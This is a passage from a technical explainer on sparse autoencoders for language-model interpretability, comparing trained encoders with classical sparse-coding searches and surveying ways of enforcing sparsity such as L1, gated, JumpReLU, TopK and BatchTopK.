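| Code z | The coefficients, limited to non-negative values |
| Encoder W, b_e and the ReLU | The first ISTA update, where W = Dᵀ/L and every entry of b_e is −λ/L |
| Decoder offset b_d | An average that one subtracts from the data before coding |
| Loss | The standard objective, up to constant factors |

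Classical methods choose the coefficients of each data vector freely, whereas an SAE computes them with an encoder that all the vectors share, so training can change them only by changing that encoder. For a given dictionary, the SAE's codes can therefore at best match those of a complete search on this loss. But gradient descent can train the encoder and the dictionary together, without searching for codes or precomputing them for the encoder to imitate.

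The encoder's weights can be copied from the dictionary or trained separately. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) sets W = Dᵀ, which halves the memory and gives each latent a single direction. Bricken and colleagues trained the two separately and found a useful difference between them. Three latents that responded to different kinds of base64 text (data written as letters and digits) had similar atoms, but their encoder rows pointed further apart, which reduced interference between the latents. This was not possible in the first section's triangle, but there is more room for it when there are many dimensions and the features are seldom active together.

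Later SAEs vary these equations. Templeton and colleagues let the columns of D have any length and, in the L1 term, multiplied each coefficient by the length of its column. This serves the same purpose as fixing the column lengths.

### From invented data to language models

According to Bricken and colleagues, Subramanian and colleagues had already used a sparse autoencoder on word vectors. The idea of using one to take features out of superposition in transformers gained attention in late 2022, when Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Conjecture is an AI safety company. The three researchers generated artificial activations from twice as many known directions as dimensions. Some directions appeared more often than others, and some tended to appear together.

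They trained SAEs on these data and, for each true direction, found the most similar atom. Somewhat to their surprise, the atoms matched the true directions almost perfectly across a nearly tenfold range of λ. Recovery also remained good when the dictionary had up to eight times as many atoms as true directions, though larger dictionaries needed a larger λ. When λ was too small, the SAE reconstructed the data well but failed to recover the directions, so low reconstruction error is poor evidence of recovery. These data were sparse sums by construction, but it is uncertain whether a language model's activations are too. The results on MLP activations from a small six-layer transformer looked different enough that the researchers called for further experiments.

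Two larger studies followed in autumn 2023:

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | One-layer transformer trained for the study |
| Activations | Mainly residual stream, 512 or 1,024 entries | MLP, 512 neurons |
| Activations used in training | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Latents per dimension | 0.5 to 8 | 1 to 256 |

Pythia is a family of openly available language models whose names give their approximate number of weights. Cunningham and colleagues could train an SAE in under an hour on one graphics processor. To measure interpretability, they had GPT-4 describe each latent from examples of text that activated it. GPT-3.5 then predicted the latent's activations on other text from the description alone, and the latent's score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations. They compared 150 latents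 per layer with individual entries of the residual stream, random directions, and directions from principal component analysis and from independent component analysis, an older method for finding statistically independent signals.

The latents scored clearly higher in the early layers of the smaller model, but the advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4, independent component analysis did about as well, and in the final layer the latents were hardly better than the alternatives. Individual entries of the residual stream were a weak comparison, since Cunningham and colleagues found them no more interpretable than random directions. Scores also varied a lot between latents, and the first five in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

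They also tested whether the latents affect the model's output. In sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should continue with "Bob". The researchers changed the name in a second copy of the sentence and transferred coefficients from one run to the other. They needed to transfer fewer latents than principal components to shift the prediction to the new name. But the dictionaries left out a good deal of information. When the researchers replaced the activations at layer 2 of the smaller model with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's perplexity, which is lower for better predictions, rose from 25 to 40. The method worked less well on MLP activations, where many latents never became active.

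Bricken and colleagues studied MLP activations in a much smaller model, with far more data. They collected activations from 40 million passages of text and trained for a million steps on batches of 8,192. Adding data made the latents look sharper and easier to interpret. Their detailed analysis covers a dictionary of 4,096 latents, eight for each neuron. They excluded 168 latents that were never active on 100 million examples and another 292 that were active on fewer than one in a million, so the ratings that follow apply to about 89% of the dictionary.

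One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is more strongly active. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so anyone who examined only neurons would probably have missed this latent.

For a broader comparison, one author rated a random sample of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He rated 412 ranges of activation, from weak to strong, across 162 latents and neurons, rather than only the strongest examples, as is usual. He scored each range on a scale up to 14, considering both the text that activates the unit and the next tokens it makes more likely. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he could not form a hypothesis.

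Latents also did better than neurons in automated ratings. Anthropic's model Claude wrote descriptions of both and then predicted activations from them, much as in Cunningham and colleagues' procedure, and its predictions were significantly better for latents. Claude also used the descriptions to judge whether a given token was among those that the latent or neuron promotes. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

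A gap of 12 points between medians is hard to attribute to one rater's taste. But it comes from a single one-layer model with 512 neurons, and neurons in larger models may be easier to interpret. The latents could also rate highly because they reflect structure in the text rather than anything the model has learned. To check this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each of the model's weight matrices and trained a new dictionary on the result. Many of its latents responded to a single token, and the team could make little sense of the others. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) weakens this evidence that the latents reflect learning, because it reports similar automated interpretability scores for SAEs trained on transformers with random weights and SAEs trained on ordinary ones.

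### Whether a stronger search would find too much

Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods before choosing a simple encoder, partly because it needed less compute. They also worried that a classical search might be "too strong" and recover features that the model has no way to extract. Explaining the model with such features would describe information that is present in the activations but plays no part in the model's behaviour. They point out that finding the sparsest code exactly is NP-hard, and that a neural network is certainly not doing that. An SAE's encoder is a linear map followed by a ReLU, like the first half of an MLP, so they expected it to be about as good as the model at recovering features.

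The argument from NP-hardness is weaker than it seems, because matching pursuit and ISTA don't solve the exact problem either. They take a limited number of simple steps, and each ISTA step has the form of a network layer.

Another objection is that an encoder with one linear map and a ReLU could easily miss something that the rest of a deep model uses. An activation after layer 20 depends on 20 rounds of attention and 20 MLPs, all of them nonlinear, and the layers above it can take several more steps to separate overlapping features. This objection matters little for the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, which has only one layer and is nearly linear after the MLP. It matters much more for the middle of a large model, where Templeton and colleagues later trained their SAEs.

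An SAE is shallower than the model but much wider than any of its layers. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, an MLP typically has about 16,000 neurons, while the encoder considered above has a million latents. Given these differences in depth and width, there is no particular reason to expect the SAE and the model to recover the same features.

Experiments can address the worry more directly than restrictions on the encoder can. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic latent's contribution from the activations, the model assigned lower probabilities to the Arabic tokens that followed. Researchers can run the same test on an atom from any dictionary, including one learned with a full search.

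## What the trained encoder loses

A sparse autoencoder can misdescribe an activation for two separate reasons. Its encoder may return a worse code than the dictionary allows, or the dictionary may contain the wrong atoms. Researchers call the first fault the amortisation gap. For an activation x, a dictionary D and the loss ℓ(z) = ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the gap is

ℓ(the encoder's code) − (the lowest ℓ(z) that any non-negative code z can reach)

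averaged over many activations. With artificial data, where the true codes are known, researchers also compare how closely the encoder and a per-input search match those codes.

Suppose x = d₁ + d₂, where d₁ and d₂ come from the triangle of directions at 120 degrees, and λ = 0.1. An encoder that takes the dot product with each atom and applies a ReLU gives the code (1/2, 1/2, 0), with a loss of 0.225. ISTA converges to (0.8, 0.8, 0), with a loss of 0.18, so the encoder's loss on this input is 0.045 higher.

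A search closes the gap but does not change the dictionary. If the atoms point in the wrong directions, even the code with the lowest loss will contain the wrong features. Whether a better encoder is worth the extra computation therefore depends on how good the dictionary is.

### Why one pass cannot always find the code

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that the usual encoder, one linear map followed by a ReLU, must have an amortisation gap, meaning that no choice of weights gives the right code for every possible input. They assume that each activation is a sum of at most K out of N features, where K is at least 2, and that every such combination can occur. They also assume that the activation has fewer than N dimensions, but enough for a search to recover the code exactly.

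The proof compares ranks. The encoder row w that should read feature 1, with an offset b, must output a when feature 1 is present alone in the amount a. This holds for every positive a only if w·d₁ = 1 and b = 0. Adding some of feature 2 must leave the output unchanged, so w·d₂ = 0, and likewise for every other feature. If all N rows satisfy these conditions, the encoder matrix times the dictionary is the N × N identity matrix, which has rank N. But that product passes through a space of only M dimensions, so its rank is at most M, which is a contradiction. O'Neill and colleagues leave the offset out of their proof, but including it would not help, because b must be 0.

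In the triangle, the encoder fails even if each feature is only ever absent or present in the amount 1. A unit for d₁ computes ReLU(w·x + b). It should give 1 on d₁, d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + d₃, and 0 on d₂ and d₃. The first three demands are

w·d₁ + b = 1

w·d₁ + w·d₂ + b = 1

w·d₁ + w·d₃ + b = 1

so w·d₂ and w·d₃ are both zero. Since d₁ = −d₂ − d₃, w·d₁ is zero as well, which leaves b = 1. On d₂ the unit then gives ReLU(0 + 1) = 1, although d₁ is absent.

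One hidden layer is enough to fix this. Write r₁, r₂ and r₃ for the dot products of x with the three atoms. For any non-negative amounts of at most two features, the amount of d₁ is exactly

(2/3) · ReLU( r₁ − r₃ + ReLU(r₃ − r₂) )

For the first section's example, x = 0.2d₁ + d₂, the formula gives the correct coefficient of 0.2 for d₁, whereas a ReLU of r₁ alone gives zero. The inner ReLU compares the two competing features before the outer ReLU computes the coefficient of d₁, and an ordinary SAE encoder has no such step.

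The theorem shows that a gap exists, but not that it is large. To meet the theorem's standard, an encoder must recover the exact amounts on every permitted input, and the result holds even when M is only one less than N. O'Neill and colleagues contrast it with older results in which a one-layer encoder that starts close to the true dictionary succeeds on most randomly drawn codes. In the triangle with equal amounts, ReLU(d₁·x) is positive on exactly the inputs that contain d₁, and only the amounts are wrong. Experiments are needed to measure how much the encoder loses in practice.

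### Stronger encoders on artificial data and on GPT-2

For most of their artificial data, O'Neill and colleagues used 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time. They matched each true feature with one latent and averaged the absolute correlations between the two, so a score of 1 means perfect recovery. To separate the encoder from the dictionary, they gave the methods different amounts of help:

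| What the method was given | Result |
|---|---|
| The true codes, to imitate | An MLP encoder (one with a hidden layer) scored about 0.1 higher than an SAE encoder |
| The true dictionary | The MLP encoder scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE encoder, and a per-input search scored highest |
| Neither | Classical sparse coding recovered the codes over 10% better than the other methods, and it and the MLP recovered the dictionary about 10% better than the SAE |

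The last row suggests that the two faults are linked. Each dictionary update uses the current codes, so poor codes can lead to poor atoms. The MLP's lead was slightly bigger in a larger version of the first test, with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. Sparse coding still did best in the last test when some features were much more common than others, but by a smaller margin.

O'Neill and colleagues drew the amounts from a standard normal distribution, which makes about half of them negative. A ReLU cannot output negative numbers, so sparse coding may owe part of its lead to the fact that it can use negative values.

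They then trained three dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on residual stream activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 768 dimensions. The activations came from 406 million tokens of web text. One dictionary had an ordinary SAE encoder, another had an MLP encoder with 8,448 hidden units, and the third used a classical search with 100 steps per batch.

To score interpretability, GPT-4o described 500 random latents from each dictionary, using the tokens that activated them most and the output tokens they promote. A second copy of GPT-4o then used each description to pick out the activating examples from a mix of activating and non-activating ones. The F1 score combines the share of its picks that were right with the share of activating examples it found, and a perfect score is 1.

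| Encoder | Relative reconstruction error | Average L0 | Dead latents | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map and ReLU | 0.061 | 36 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP | 0.055 | 31 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Classical search | 0.070 | 19 | none | about 0.6 |

The L0 for the search leaves out coefficients below 0.00001, since none of them reached exactly zero.

O'Neill and colleagues say the MLP's large lead needs further investigation. They also say they had not optimised the search for a problem of this size, so its score probably understates what classical methods can do. All the descriptions came from the strongest activations, where latents tend to look clearest.

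Bricken and colleagues worried that a stronger encoder might find features that the model cannot extract. The GPT-2 result doesn't settle this, because a latent can fit its description well without affecting the model's behaviour. But it is evidence against the related fear that stronger encoders produce latents nobody can interpret.

### Combinations missing from the training data

A trained encoder may also depend on which features happened to occur together in its training data, whereas a search does not once the dictionary is fixed. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this by holding out combinations of features. Feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with features from the second half in the test data. They trained a classifier on each method's codes to predict whether the amount of feature 1 was above 0.5.

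Their smallest example has three features in two dimensions, like the triangle. They trained on the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3) and tested on (1, 3). When they added a hidden layer of 256 units to the encoder, it recovered the codes almost perfectly on the training pairs but was completely wrong on the new pair, assigning those inputs to the pairs it had been trained on. One hidden layer can compute the right code for all three pairs of the triangle, so the encoder probably had enough capacity, but training on two pairs did not produce weights that work for the third. This seriously limits the MLP encoder as a remedy, because O'Neill and colleagues tested theirs only on data like the training data.

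Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested larger problems with 50 to 10,000 features. As an upper bound, they ran FISTA with the true dictionary. This method classified the held-out combinations with about 97% accuracy at every size, so the activations contained enough information for the task.

They also ran classical dictionary learning, which alternates between FISTA and dictionary updates. With up to 500 features, it reached 92% accuracy on the held-out combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the raw activations. They say in one place that this advantage holds up to 500 features and in another that it holds up to 1,000. With 5,000 features, the method failed. Its atoms had an average cosine similarity of about 0.25 with the true directions, and its codes were about as poor as those of the SAEs. With 10,000 features, the correlation between its codes and the true ones was about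 0.3. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

### Which fault is larger

To test whether the encoder or the dictionary caused the poor recovery of the true codes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. The correlation with the true codes stayed at roughly 0.15 to 0.4, about the same as with the encoder. Classical dictionary learning reached 0.75 to 0.95 on problems small enough for it to succeed. With 5,000 features, tuning FISTA's λ raised the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.4 at best, still far below the result with the true dictionary.

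The SAEs also selected the wrong atoms. With 5,000 features, 10 of them present, a ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents, and only about one of those matched a feature that was present. A TopK SAE, which keeps only the largest coefficients, activated the right number of latents but nearly always the wrong ones.

Only the TopK SAE with 100 features learned a good dictionary, with atoms that had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true directions. FISTA with that dictionary scored 0.87, while the TopK encoder's own codes scored no more than about 0.45 in a separate experiment of the same size. FISTA's search seems to have helped a great deal in this case.

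Barin-Pacela and colleagues have given two accounts of these results. In the abstract in the conference proceedings, they blame the encoder and write that a search substantially improves results on new combinations, even with an SAE's dictionary. In an updated version of the full paper, they blame the dictionary and write that the search does not close the gap, though they still describe consistent improvements from it in an appendix.

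A newer experiment suggests that both accounts can be right, depending on the dictionary. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated a million artificial activations with 768 dimensions and about 60 active features each. They trained SAEs on these activations and recomputed the codes with FISTA, keeping each SAE's dictionary fixed. The table gives the results when all features were equally common. The last two columns show the correlation with the true codes.

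| SAE | True features | Cosine similarity of atoms to true directions | Encoder | FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

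With a good dictionary, the encoder loses a noticeable part of the code, and a search recovers most of it. The search achieves almost nothing when the dictionary is bad.

Choi and colleagues' results also cast doubt on whether classical methods must fail with thousands of features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used 5,000 training vectors when they varied the number of features. With 5,000 features and 10 active at a time, each feature appears in only about ten vectors. In their own test with 100 features, classical dictionary learning scored about 0.5 when each feature appeared about ten times and 0.98 when it appeared about a hundred times. Too little data could therefore explain much of the failure.

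Data are not the whole explanation, because plain sparse coding also broke down on a real language model with far more of them. Choi and colleagues ran it on 500 million tokens' worth of activations from Pythia-160M, and 9,767 of the 12,288 atoms were dead. They made two changes:

1. After FISTA has chosen the active atoms, they refit the coefficients without the L1 penalty, which removes the shrinkage. This left no dead atoms, but 3,191 atoms were near-copies of others.
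2. They penalise pairs of very similar atoms that are active on the same input. This removed the copies.

With both changes, the method recovered the dictionary and codes almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings, which ranged from 3,072 to 12,288 features and from equal to very unequal feature frequencies. On real activations, independent training runs of the method agreed with one another more than SAE runs did on average, though less than on artificial data. The method takes more compute to train than an SAE, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on small models.

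The teams of O'Neill and Barin-Pacela, which share one member, David Klindt, both find that an SAE encoder falls short of a search with the true dictionary, and that classical methods learn better dictionaries on small problems. O'Neill's team recommends more expressive encoders as the remedy, whereas Barin-Pacela's team now regards dictionary learning at scale as the main open problem. Nobody knows the true dictionary for a language model, so we can't tell which row of the table above applies.

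### A small advantage on Gemma

For real activations, researchers can at least compare how useful the codes are. Barin-Pacela and colleagues learned dictionaries of 16,384 atoms from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about two billion weights. They trained classifiers on the codes for eight text-classification datasets. This followed a test by Kantamneni and colleagues in which SAE codes did no better than raw activations.

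| Input to the classifier | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Codes from classical dictionary learning | 95.79% |
| Raw activations (linear probe) | 95.62% |
| Codes from a TopK SAE | 94.63% |

The classical codes scored higher than the SAE's on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points. They scored only 0.17 points higher than raw activations on average, and lower on two datasets. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, their lead over raw activations was also 0.17 points, or about two of the 1,000 test examples in each dataset.

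The test texts resembled the training texts, so the experiment doesn't show whether a search handles new combinations of features in language better than a trained encoder does. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that holds out combinations of concepts in natural text. They do show that a search is practical with 16,384 atoms, but Templeton and colleagues used far more.

### Between one pass and a full search

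Several methods recover part of what the encoder loses without running a full search throughout training. The simplest is inference-time optimisation, which O'Neill and colleagues credit to Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind. It keeps a trained SAE's decoder but computes codes by search instead of using the encoder. Training needs no extra computation, but reading a running model then requires the search computation described in the previous section.

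Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that starting FISTA from the encoder's code made no difference after 100 steps, as expected for a convex problem. With ten steps or fewer, it helped modestly for TopK SAEs and hardly at all for the others. The SAE's decoder was more useful as a starting point for classical dictionary learning. With 100 features, it saved roughly 20 to 50 rounds of updates and led to the same final result as a random start. With 5,000 or more features, the advantage disappeared.

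Another option is to build a search into the SAE and train the two together. The encoder in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) is matching pursuit, the greedy search that adds one atom at a time. Training adjusts the atoms by passing gradients back through all the steps. Each step after the first depends on the earlier choices, so two overlapping atoms no longer both account for the same part of the activation.

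Costa and colleagues expected matching pursuit to help with hierarchies, such as a general feature for animals and a specific one for dogs. They created 20 synthetic features, 11 of them general, and gave three of the general ones three specific features each. Ordinary ReLU SAEs mixed the specific atoms with their general ones. The matching-pursuit SAE kept the levels separate and preserved the similarities within a level unless they were too strong.

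On four vision models, an SAE that encodes with matching pursuit reconstructed activations better than other SAEs with the same number of active latents. One can also change that number after training, because another step of matching pursuit never increases the error. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) restates this guarantee from the original work on matching pursuit. The guarantee covers only reconstruction, so it doesn't ensure that the selected atoms are the right ones.

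Greedy selection has its own drawbacks. If an activation is d₁ + 0.5d₂, and the dot product of the two directions is 0.5, matching pursuit first gives d₁ a coefficient of 1.25, because part of d₂ lies along d₁, and then gives d₂ only 0.375. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that matching pursuit also cannot drop an atom it selected by mistake, whereas FISTA keeps adjusting all the coefficients together.

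The evidence for language models is less favourable. When Choi and colleagues classified text with the single most informative latent, the matching-pursuit SAE scored 0.67 on both Pythia-160M and GPT-2 Small, while the other SAEs scored between 0.70 and 0.75 (chance is 0.5). Costa and colleagues present the method as a way to study hierarchical features and do not claim it is a better SAE in general.

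Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, blame the shared encoder for a wider set of problems, including dead latents, feature splitting (several narrow latents replace one broad latent) and feature absorption (a general latent does not activate because a more specific one has taken over its direction). They found that greater sparsity typically made several of these problems worse, and that relying less on a shared encoder made them significantly milder. Their locally amortised SAE is a compromise that groups related latents by the angles between them, to avoid the computation needed for a separate search on every input.

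The encoder is unlikely to be the only cause. Merging atoms that occur together can lower the L1 penalty, as shown earlier, so a full search could also absorb "animal" into "dog". In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) make the general point that codes closer to those found by a per-input search are not necessarily closer to the intended features. A search finds the best code for a given loss, but that loss may favour the wrong description.

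## How sparsity is enforced

Sparse autoencoders need a substitute for L0, the number of non-zero coefficients, because gradient descent cannot penalise it directly. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how the loss responds to a small change in that weight. L0 stays the same if a coefficient moves from 0.30 to 0.31, and jumps by one only when a coefficient reaches or leaves zero. As Barez and colleagues point out, its derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, so an L0 penalty would have no effect on the weight updates.

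Some methods penalise a quantity that has a useful gradient. Others fix the number of active latents in advance and train only on the reconstruction error.

### L1 and shrinkage

The L1 penalty is the oldest substitute, and its side effect is easy to derive. Suppose an activation consists of one atom of length one in the amount a, and the SAE gives it the coefficient c. The loss is

(a − c)² + λc

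For c > 0, the loss (a − c)² + λc has derivative −2(a − c) + λ, which is zero at c = a − λ/2. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the best coefficient is 0.9. The correct coefficient of 1 has a loss of 0.2, while 0.9 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19. This systematic underestimate, called shrinkage, does not make the code sparser here, because both codes have one non-zero coefficient.

With a true L0 penalty, keeping the atom at its full amount a would add λ to the loss, and dropping it would add a². The loss would therefore be lowest if the atom kept its full amount whenever a is above √λ, or about 0.45 for λ = 0.2. L1 can impose the same cut-off only with λ at about 0.9, and it then subtracts 0.45 from every coefficient that survives, so an amount of 1 becomes 0.55.

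In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues measured shrinkage in trained SAEs by comparing the lengths of reconstructions with those of the original activations. Reconstructions were too short, and the bias grew with λ. Scaling the coefficients back up afterwards did not fully repair the damage, because the penalty had also affected the directions the encoder and decoder learned.

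### Separating the decision to fire from the amount

An ordinary SAE encoder decides whether a latent is active and also estimates its coefficient. Only the first job needs a sparsity penalty, so the gated SAE splits the two:

z = 1[π > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_m(x − b_d) + b_m), with π = W_g(x − b_d) + b_g

The first factor, the gate, is 1 for latents that may fire and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The gate is a step function, so it has the same problem as L0 and passes no gradient back. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train it through two additional terms in the loss:

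‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ReLU(π)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂′‖²

Here x̂′ is the reconstruction that a frozen copy of the decoder produces from the code ReLU(π). The last two terms train the gate much as if it were the encoder of an ordinary SAE. The gate's values shrink, but this does little harm because they only determine which latents fire. Freezing the copy prevents the last term from changing the dictionary.

The rows of W_m are rescaled copies of the rows of W_g, so a gated SAE has only two more parameters per latent than an ordinary one. Each training step takes up to 50% more compute, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared gated SAEs with ordinary ones that had 50% more latents. On a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, the gated SAEs reconstructed activations better at any given L0. They needed about half as many active latents for comparable reconstruction, and the shrinkage disappeared. Raters,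 who mostly did not know which SAE a latent came from, scored its interpretability as 0, 1 or 2. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, but the difference could be due to chance.

Because the gate and the amount use the same directions, the whole encoder is equivalent to one linear map followed by a function called JumpReLU:

JumpReLU(u) = u if u > τ, and 0 otherwise

With τ = √λ, this is exactly the optimal rule for a single atom under an L0 penalty. In a later paper from 2024, Rajamanoharan and others dropped the separate gate, learned a threshold τ for each latent, and penalised L0 directly.

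This requires a gradient for τ, which they obtained with a straight-through estimator. The SAE computes its output with the real JumpReLU, but training uses a substitute for its derivative. The substitute is reasonable because the average L0 over many inputs changes smoothly with τ, even though L0 on a single input does not. Suppose τ is 0.5 and the value entering the JumpReLU lies within 0.01 of it on 40 of 10,000 inputs. Raising τ by 0.001 would then switch the latent off on about two inputs. The estimator calculates this rate from the inputs whose values fall in a narrow window around the threshold.

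The width of the window must be tuned, along with λ and the initial thresholds. But Barez and colleagues report that JumpReLU SAEs have achieved the best reconstruction at a given L0, mainly in tests on Google's Gemma models.

### Fixing the number of active latents

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided the penalty altogether. Their encoder computes a value for every latent, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

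z = TopK(W(x − b_d))

A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest latent activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, an idea from Makhzani and Frey (2013). The researcher therefore chooses the number of active latents (L0) directly instead of tuning a penalty weight λ. The loss is mainly the reconstruction error, so nothing pushes the surviving coefficients towards zero. Gao and colleagues found that, with 32,768 latents, TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than ReLU SAEs at the same L0 and about as well as gated SAEs. Their lead over ReLU SAEs grew with dictionary size, and it was larger still when measured by how well the language model predicted text from the reconstructed activations.

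TopK uses the same number of latents, k, for every input, although a comma may need fewer than a word in the middle of a legal argument. BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda proposed in 2024, instead keeps the Bk largest values across a batch of B activations, so the number of latents can vary between inputs.

This example uses k = 2 and two activations, one from a simple input and one from a complex input. It assumes that the atoms are perpendicular unit vectors and that the encoder's values are the correct amounts. The values are 3.0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for the simple input, and 2.0, 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9 for the complex one.

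| Method | Kept for the simple input | Kept for the complex input | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 3.0, 0.4 | 2.0, 1.5 | 2.30 |
| BatchTopK | 3.0 | 2.0, 1.5, 1.2 | 1.02 |

Both methods use four latents, but BatchTopK leaves less than half the error because it spends a latent on 1.2 rather than 0.4.

A drawback is that the code for one activation now depends on the other activations in its batch. On its own, the complex input would get only two latents. After training, researchers therefore replace the shared budget with a single threshold for all latents, estimated from the training batches. A threshold of 1 would give the codes in the table, whatever else was in the batch. The finished SAE is a JumpReLU SAE with the same τ for every latent.

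According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. Results were mixed when BatchTopK and JumpReLU were compared on Gemma by how much their reconstructions worsened the model's predictions.

### How many latents should be active

All of these methods require choosing L0, either directly through k or indirectly through λ. Researchers commonly train SAEs at several values and plot reconstruction error against L0, as if the choice were a matter of preference. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value and that an SAE trained at any other value learns the wrong atoms.

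One paper reports an experiment on artificial activations built from 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. On average, 11 features were present at a time, and some tended to occur together or apart. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11, matching that average, learned all the features. With an L0 of 18, some atoms became mixtures of features, but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every atom included positive amounts of features that tended to occur with its own feature and negative amounts of those that tended not to. The paper suggests that in a language model, an atom for French poetry might similarly contain a meaningless negative amount of a "Harry Potter" feature.

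A simple example shows why too tight a budget has this effect. Suppose a code can use only one latent, and d₂ accompanies d₁ in half of the inputs that contain d₁. The two directions are perpendicular, and each feature has an amount of 1 when present. An atom equal to d₁ leaves a squared error of 1 when both features are present and 0 when d₁ is alone, for an average of 0.5. An atom tilted 32 degrees from d₁ towards d₂ leaves 0.11 when both are present and 0.28 when d₁ is alone, for an average of about 0.19. The tilted atom therefore reconstructs these inputs much better on average, even though it matches neither feature.

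The same thing happened in the larger experiment. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. In a smaller test with a true L0 of 2, they started an SAE at the correct dictionary with its L0 set to 1.8, and training moved it away from that dictionary.

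Starting training with L0 too high is safer than starting with it too low. When L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training, the SAE still learned the correct features, but when L0 rose from 2 to 11, many atoms stayed wrong.

To find the right L0 without knowing the features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compute the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of atoms. Atoms that mix several features overlap more than atoms that each represent one feature, because the mixtures have features in common. In the artificial data, the average was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B, the L0 chosen this way was also where classifiers using a few latents best predicted labelled concepts. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0.

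The overlap measure is less reliable than the argument about mixing because it assumes that true features are perpendicular or nearly so. That holds in these experiments, but related features in a language model may really overlap. The measure's agreement with classification on Gemma gives it some independent support. Gao and colleagues' results on GPT-2 Small are also partly consistent with an intermediate L0 being best, since single latents predicted known concepts better as k rose, then worse again. But simple token patterns described the latents better when k was small, so the best L0 depends partly on the test.

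### Setting how often each latent fires

L0 is an average over inputs, so SAEs with the same L0 can differ greatly in how often individual latents activate. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) instead control each latent's activation frequency. Their method, group bias adaptation, divides the latents into groups and gives each group a target frequency, for example ten targets spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10% of tokens down to 0.1%.

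Gradient descent trains the weights on reconstruction error alone, and a separate rule sets each latent's offset. Every 50 steps, the algorithm lowers the offset of any latent that has fired more often than its target and raises the offset of any that has almost never fired. This should help because, in controlled experiments reported in the published version of the work, Chen and colleagues found that a latent reliably learns a feature when it fires as often as the feature appears in the data. They also prove that a version of the algorithm recovers all the features in data drawn from their statistical model.

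Group bias adaptation and TopK both recovered nearly all of 4,096 features in an easy synthetic test where every input contained exactly three. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a harder test from the published version, with 128 features in 42 dimensions. Half the inputs in that test contained 3 features and the other half contained 20, and a feature counted as recovered if some atom had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it.

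| Method | Setting | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | k = 20 | 98.4% |
| TopK | k = 30 | 24.2% |
| TopK | k = 50 | 23.4% |
| Group bias adaptation | Targets from 0.1% to 50% | 100% |
| Group bias adaptation | Targets from 0.1% to 1% | 3.9% |

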